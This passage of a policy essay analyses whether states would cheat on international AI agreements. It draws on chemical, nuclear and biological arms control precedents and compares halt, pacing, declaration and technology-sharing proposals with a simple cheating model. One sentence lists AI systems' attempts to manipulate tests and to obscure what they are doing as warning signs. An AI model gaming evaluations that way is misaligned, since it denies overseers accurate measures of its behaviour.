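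Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons. Six months later, someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. A Soviet chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, had revealed the existence of these agents in the early 1990s, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals for inspectors to monitor did not include them until 2020.

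Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention did well with what states declared and much less well with what they hid, as the IAEA had in Iraq. But the convention's approach to definitions could help with AI. It bans any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon, whether or not the chemical is on a list. The lists mainly determine what states must declare and where inspectors go. An AI agreement could likewise ban a kind of system in general terms and use chip counts only to decide which sites to inspect. A model trained with too few chips to trigger an inspection could then still be illegal, just as Novichok weapons were before Novichok was added to the lists in 2020.

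### Which case is closest?

Daley places advanced computing between missile silos and biotechnology in how easily it can be hidden. A data centre with 10,000 chips is a large industrial site, more like a silo than a fermenter. A team doing forbidden research inside a legal AI company is much more like Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme that operated under civilian cover. As training methods improve and smaller sites become sufficient, AI work will become easier to hide, closer to biotechnology.

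The gain from cheating on an AI agreement could be closer to the nuclear case. Neither germs nor nerve gas offered a realistic way to dominate a nuclear-armed rival, but some governments think a large lead in AI might. Cheating on AI limits could therefore be as tempting as cheating on nuclear limits and as easy to hide as a biological weapons program. The main consolation is that AI developers need chips from a few factories, whereas a biological weapons maker can grow more germs from a small sample.

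The response to cheating on an AI agreement would depend on who cheated. The United States struck Syrian targets after the 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, and did so again with Britain and France after a chlorine attack in 2018. When Russia blocked the UN investigation in the Security Council, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to let the OPCW name attackers. The Soviet Union faced nothing comparable over Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons program. Western leaders kept the matter quiet because they wanted Gorbachev to survive and had other agreements to finish with him. If China or the United States broke an AI agreement, a similarly muted response seems more likely.

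A chemical attack leaves victims whose blood and clothing investigators can test, but a secret AI system might be used for research or espionage, with no visible attack like the one on Khan Shaykhun to force other governments to act.

### Objections that matter for cheating

Several prominent objections to the nuclear comparison have little bearing on whether a state would keep a promise to limit AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, criticises American officials for describing AI as a new Manhattan Project. She finds the comparison more helpful as a warning about concentrated power, since the head of an AI company can decide to release a model much as an American president alone can order a nuclear launch. These are good reasons to be careful about the AI race and about how AI companies are governed.

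Gibbons quotes a related difference from Panda and Christopher LaRoche's 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy": nuclear history contains nothing like the public release of a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve. This matters a great deal for misuse by criminals, but less for a secret project, whose owner would release nothing. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) give one reason for urgency in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*: AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules. Domestic control would also help with cheating, because a government that cannot see what its own companies are doing cannot credibly promise another government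 that they will stop.

Most of the objections that change the calculation suggest that an AI agreement would be harder to keep than a nuclear one. A secret project can be hidden among ordinary uses of AI, a violator can use vague definitions to dispute the charge, and a lasting gap between the parties gives the weaker one a reason to cheat. Horowitz and Kahn's argument about gradual value suggests the opposite, because it implies that a modest violation would bring only a modest gain.

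## Which AI agreements would leave least to gain from cheating?

Negotiators can choose what an AI agreement forbids, and their choice affects which countries would sign as well as every term in the formula for cheating. An agreement that nobody wants to break is of little use if the United States or China refuses to join.

Four published designs show how much AI agreements can vary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt to the development of stronger AI. Amodei wants to slow development, starting with his own company. Daley describes an agreement to declare and monitor large training runs without capping them. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, analyses a bargain in which the leader of a technology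 race shares discoveries and the follower stops racing. The entries in the table are rough judgements.

| Design | Gain (*G*) | Cost (*c*) | Detection in time (*p*) | Loss if caught (*L*) | Who might join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt | Very large | High, since the chips must be hidden | Good for big sites, poor for small ones | Sanctions, then sabotage | Governments that fear losing control of AI |
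| Slower pace | Depends on how much others slow down | Low, since chips stay legal | Good only where evaluators have access | Small so far | American companies first |
| Declared training runs | The value of surprise | Low | Moderate | Agreed in advance | Rivals that doubt a lead would last |
| Shared technology | Large | Low | Can be imperfect | The end of sharing | A leader and a follower some distance apart |

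### A worldwide halt

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban all training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous system. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit. People could go on using existing models.

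Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. At the speeds assumed earlier, 16 H100s could perform 10²² calculations in 18 days but would need about five years to perform 10²⁴. A hundred such groups working together could perform 10²⁴ in 18 days, so the rule constrains a small company much more than a state that can coordinate many hidden sites.

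The chip rule raises both *c* and *p*. A state could no longer fill an unmonitored data centre with legal chips and then misuse them. Inspectors who found a hidden data centre would not have to work out what it had computed, because its existence alone would be a violation. The Acheson–Lilienthal committee wanted to treat national uranium plants the same way.

Better training methods would gradually defeat the limit on calculations, so the agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes verification harder. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, then after two years the 16 chips could do in 50 days what would take them five years today. If the research ban held improvement to a doubling each year, they would need 15 months. The agreement therefore depends heavily on its research limits, which would be much harder for inspectors to check than the number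 of chips.

A halt leaves *G* about as high as a zero agreement does, because a cheating state would be advancing while everyone else stood still, possibly for decades. Its rivals might also have trouble restarting, because after a long halt their researchers would have moved on, as the American experts on Fogbank did.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. They judged that the halt would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at the time of writing, in late 2025, but warned that delay would make a feedback loop in AI research more likely. That loop has since begun to show in the pace of model improvement.

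A halt also has to cover almost everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. The two countries would run the agreement through an executive council, offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and sanction those that refused to join. This seems workable for countries that depend on one of the two for chips. But it assumes that Washington and Beijing are both frightened enough to want the agreement, and Scher and colleagues accept that they are not.

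### Slowing down, one company at a time

In September 2026 Amodei set out a three-step plan that would let training continue. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, so that they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones, including China.

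Only the first step has begun. Anthropic committed to it in September. At the end of November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators had started work and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. He also outlines a possible American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting the law to be a minimum that individual American states could exceed, and wanting companies that obey it to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

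No government has promised anything under this plan, so no government can yet cheat on it. For companies, the weak point is *L*. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties. This is a good objection to the voluntary version, and a law with real penalties would answer it within the United States, but such a law would do nothing about a secret project in China.

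Bauschard notes that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. A six-month lead would last a year if American companies worked at half speed while Chinese ones did not slow, and 18 months at two-thirds speed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than any American lead could cover, so he considers an international deal probably necessary. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

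The arithmetic may be too pessimistic. Chinese companies learn from American models, for instance by training their own models on the answers, which is called distillation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would leave these companies less to distil and less worth stealing, so they would slow down too. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, contends that people who worry that pacing would let China win the race misread Chinese capabilities.

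If China eventually joined, an agreement to slow down would tempt a cheater less than an agreement to halt. A state that secretly worked at full speed for a year while the others worked at half speed would gain a lead of six months' normal progress. Under a halt, it would gain a full year's. But a slower pace is harder to define than a halt, so a state accused of going too fast would have more room to argue.

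### Declaring large training runs

Under Daley's agreement, the United States and China could train models of any size as long as they declared large runs in advance. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. The parties would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

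Cheating here means training in secret a model that one could have trained openly, so *G* is only the value of surprise. Suppose a model is worth 100 to a state whose rival knows nothing about it, and 90 if the rival has had warning. Then *G* is 10. If *c* is zero and *L* is 10, the break-even detection probability *p*\* is 50 per cent. Under a ban on the same model, *G* would be 100 and *p*\* would be 91 per cent. Inspectors of ordinary ability might therefore be able to protect the first agreement but not the ban.

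But surprise could be worth much more than 10. If a warned rival could catch up or sabotage the project, the declared model might be worth only 20, which would make *G* 80 and *p*\* 89 per cent. Daley therefore attaches three conditions: both sides must expect AI development to continue, neither must think a small temporary lead would bring a long-lasting monopoly, and the risk of an emergency mobilisation must outweigh the benefits of concealment. If a large lead could be decisive, the country ahead would have no reason to give the country behind the warning it would want.

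The agreement is relatively easy to keep because it requires so little. Two governments could honestly declare every step they take and still be working towards a system that neither could control.

Wagman thinks rivals should also agree to slow or pause particular work when certain warning signs appear, rather than try to negotiate a permanent speed limit. Her examples include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, unusual increases in chip use, and methods that make it harder for people to see what a system is doing.

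Governments might well sign an agreement that takes effect only when a warning sign appears more readily than a cap, since they would give up nothing until then. But the temptation to cheat would come all at once, because the limits would apply just when a state thinks it is close to something powerful. The laboratory that had to stop would also hold much of the evidence. The first warning sign may have appeared already, given how fast OpenAI's agents improved at research tasks in 2026. An agreement signed now would have to either take effect immediately or set its trigger above that level.

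### Technology in return for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with civilian nuclear power to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager ask whether a leader in AI could strike a similar bargain. In their model, two states do research over many rounds, with partly random results. Small advances bring benefits along the way but sometimes cause accidents that hurt both states. The first state to reach a major milestone, such as transformative AI, wins a large prize at the other's expense. In each round, the leader can share some of its discoveries.

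Paying the follower to stop racing would not work as well as sharing knowledge with it. If the leader paid a little each year, it would eventually get so far ahead that the follower could no longer threaten to race, and the payments would stop. The follower would foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at once, the follower could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word.

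When the prize is large, a race is avoidable only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. A calculation much simpler than theirs shows why. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the follower would win it with probability *w*. If the follower races, it expects to gain 100*w* plus 5 from smaller advances. Sharing is worth 30 to it, so it accepts only if *w* is below 25 per cent. The leader expects to lose 100*w* if the follower races, plus 5 from accidents. It would lose 20 by sharing, so it makes the offer only if *w* is above 15 per cent. They can therefore agree only when *w* is between 15 and 25 per cent, because a closer follower would rather race, and the leader would rather risk a race than share with a more distant one.

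Nobody can say whether the United States and China are in that range. Six months may be a small gap or a very large one, depending on how quickly AI speeds up its own development.

Stafford and Trager also find that such bargains can hold even when monitoring is imperfect. A leader that hides discoveries from the follower usually loses the revenue from selling products based on them. A follower caught cheating faces losses that include all the technology it would have received later, which the leader can withhold simply by ending the transfers.

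The shared technology could help the follower cheat. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974. Stafford and Trager acknowledge the criticism that civilian nuclear aid has spread weapons technology, but point out that only nine of about 40 countries able to build nuclear weapons have done so. They think civilian aid was an important reason why countries such as Egypt and Ukraine have no nuclear weapons. American security guarantees and pressure also influenced many of these decisions, so it is hard to know how much of the restraint was due to civilian aid.

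Sharing civilian technology is riskier with AI than with nuclear power, because knowledge that improves a medical model may also improve a hacking model. The essays from Perry World House and RAND suggest an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses. A cartel could share finished services, such as drug discovery run on the leader's own chips, and keep the methods to itself. A cheater would then gain less useful knowledge, but the follower would depend on the leader and lose the ability to resume racing that made the original bargain credible.

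### Is a ceiling more like a cap or a ban?

A limit on AI capability near the level of today's models at first looks like a cap on nuclear weapons. Everyone would keep useful systems, and the victims of a small violation could use theirs to defend themselves, for example by finding and fixing the software flaws that a slightly better secret model would exploit.

Nuclear caps are stable because additional warheads soon make little difference. Stafford and Trager think AI is closer to the race for a first bomb, in which nearly all the benefit came from finishing the weapon. Small advances in AI are useful, but a much larger jump may lie ahead.

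A ceiling meant to prevent superintelligence has to be set below that jump. A cheater that made the jump would have something nobody else had, as it would under a zero agreement. If Horowitz and Kahn are right that the value of AI rises gradually, there is no such jump, and the ceiling works much more like a cap.

Permitted systems also help the cheater. A state that starts from a strong legal model has less left to do in secret, so inspectors have less time to find it. Suppose that under a low ceiling a decisive system would take 30 months of secret work and be worth 100, because the victims have little to defend themselves with. Under a ceiling near the current frontier it would take six months and be worth only 50. Inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of discovering the project each month, and governments need three months to respond. With *c* at zero and *L* at 10:

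| | Low ceiling | Ceiling near the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating (*G*) | 100 | 50 |
| Secret work needed | 30 months | 6 months |
| Chance of detection in time (*p*) | 94% | 27% |
| Break-even detection probability (*p*\*) | 91% | 83% |

A cheater would expect to lose under the low ceiling but gain under the high one, even though the prize is half as large under the high ceiling. To deter the six-month project, permitted systems would have to reduce *G* from 100 to below 4. These numbers are made up, but shortening the project lowers *p* so much that permitted systems would have to provide extremely good protection to compensate.

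By this reasoning, the best ceiling on training is well below the level at which AI becomes dangerous, wherever that is. The halt proposed by Scher and colleagues seems to have such a ceiling, but its limit of 10²⁴ calculations applies only to new training. Existing models trained with many more calculations would remain in use, and a state could use them for secret research. A halt agreed in 2025 would have left cheaters with weaker models than one agreed now. Governments could reduce the problem a little by confining the strongest existing models to monitored data centres, but this would not remove copies that someone had already hidden.

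### Would China accept second place?

Salib and Simon Goldstein expect China to refuse permanent second place in AI. They therefore think the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's AI development, and to drop the threat in exchange for a mutual slowdown. The obvious way to throttle China is to restrict its access to chips. The aim is to make staying outside the agreement worse for China than joining.

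Getting a country to sign is only part of the problem, because a country that signs under pressure may be more eager to cheat. In the earlier example, with *G* and *L* at 10 and *c* at zero, a country that counted staying second as a loss of 5 had a *p*\* of 75 per cent. Suppose the United States now supplies that country with chips worth 10 unless it finds evidence of cheating. A secret cheater receives the chips too, and loses them only if caught. Losing them adds to the punishment, which effectively raises *L* to 20 and lowers *p*\* to 50 per cent. If the United States only threatened to throttle and then kept its restrictions in place after China signed, *p*\* would stay at 75 per cent.

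This requires China to want American chips, and it may want them less than Washington assumes. The Washington Times reported that the Trump administration lifted its outright ban on selling Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, subject to a 25 per cent export tax. Months later no sale was final, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified that Chinese policy was one of the obstacles. China can also retaliate: according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, it has reduced its dependence on the American market and has already withheld shipments of critical minerals and magnets.

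American policy is another difficulty. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. The second Trump administration has signalled a return to the older aim of a relative advantage, which would still keep China behind. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* says the United States could make deals with China over technology controls or enforce them robustly, but considers a middle path more likely. Half-enforced restrictions are a weak threat, and a government that changes its policy every few years will find it hard to make a credible promise to keep supplying chips.

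Amodei's plan has the same tension. He wants China to coordinate on safety while the United States keeps its export controls in place, and China could reasonably see that as a request to slow down while it is already behind.

Throttling might also provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. Bauschard cites FP Analytics' warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the lead became permanent. A successful throttle would widen that lead. It would also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip factories. If China did so, inspectors would lose much of the advantage of having few factories to watch.

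There is little evidence of what Beijing would accept. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, which fits the claim that China would resist being held in second place. Xi's call in November 2026 for coordination and human control leaves open whether China would accept limits on capability. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* reports a less guarded view, though second-hand. When its American writer remarked to someone in Beijing that the superpowers had taken more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up nuclear coordination, the person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

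Some American critics have the opposite worry, that China would sign too readily. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) claims that Beijing favors AI arms control because it intends to cheat. It argues that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. The difference in openness is real, and Rusk conceded much the same about nuclear tests in 1963. That difference would make *p* lower in China, which is an argument for better inspection there, but it does not establish what Chinese leaders intend.

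A ceiling somewhat above today's best models would remove China's objection, but the United States would then have to give up its lead. If it valued that lead at 5, its *p*\* would rise from 50 to 75 per cent. Both countries would probably accept a ceiling only if each thought the danger of an unrestrained race outweighed its own loss of rank.

### Who would move first?

The Center for American Progress argues that talks on pacing require mutual self-interest rather than trust, and that important groups may ignore the idea until one of the two governments treats it as at least possible. Someone therefore has to send a signal that involves enough sacrifice to be believed.

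Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a similar pause by a single company, which would stop training more capable models, move its staff to safety work and products, and resume training if nobody followed.

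A short pause is a sensible way to begin in a stag hunt, because it risks only part of a lead and may change what the other player expects. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, the rival uses the time to catch up. Irving admits that the condition is awkward to apply, since a company would have to decide whether to resume based on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' actions, and companies seldom act on such evidence.
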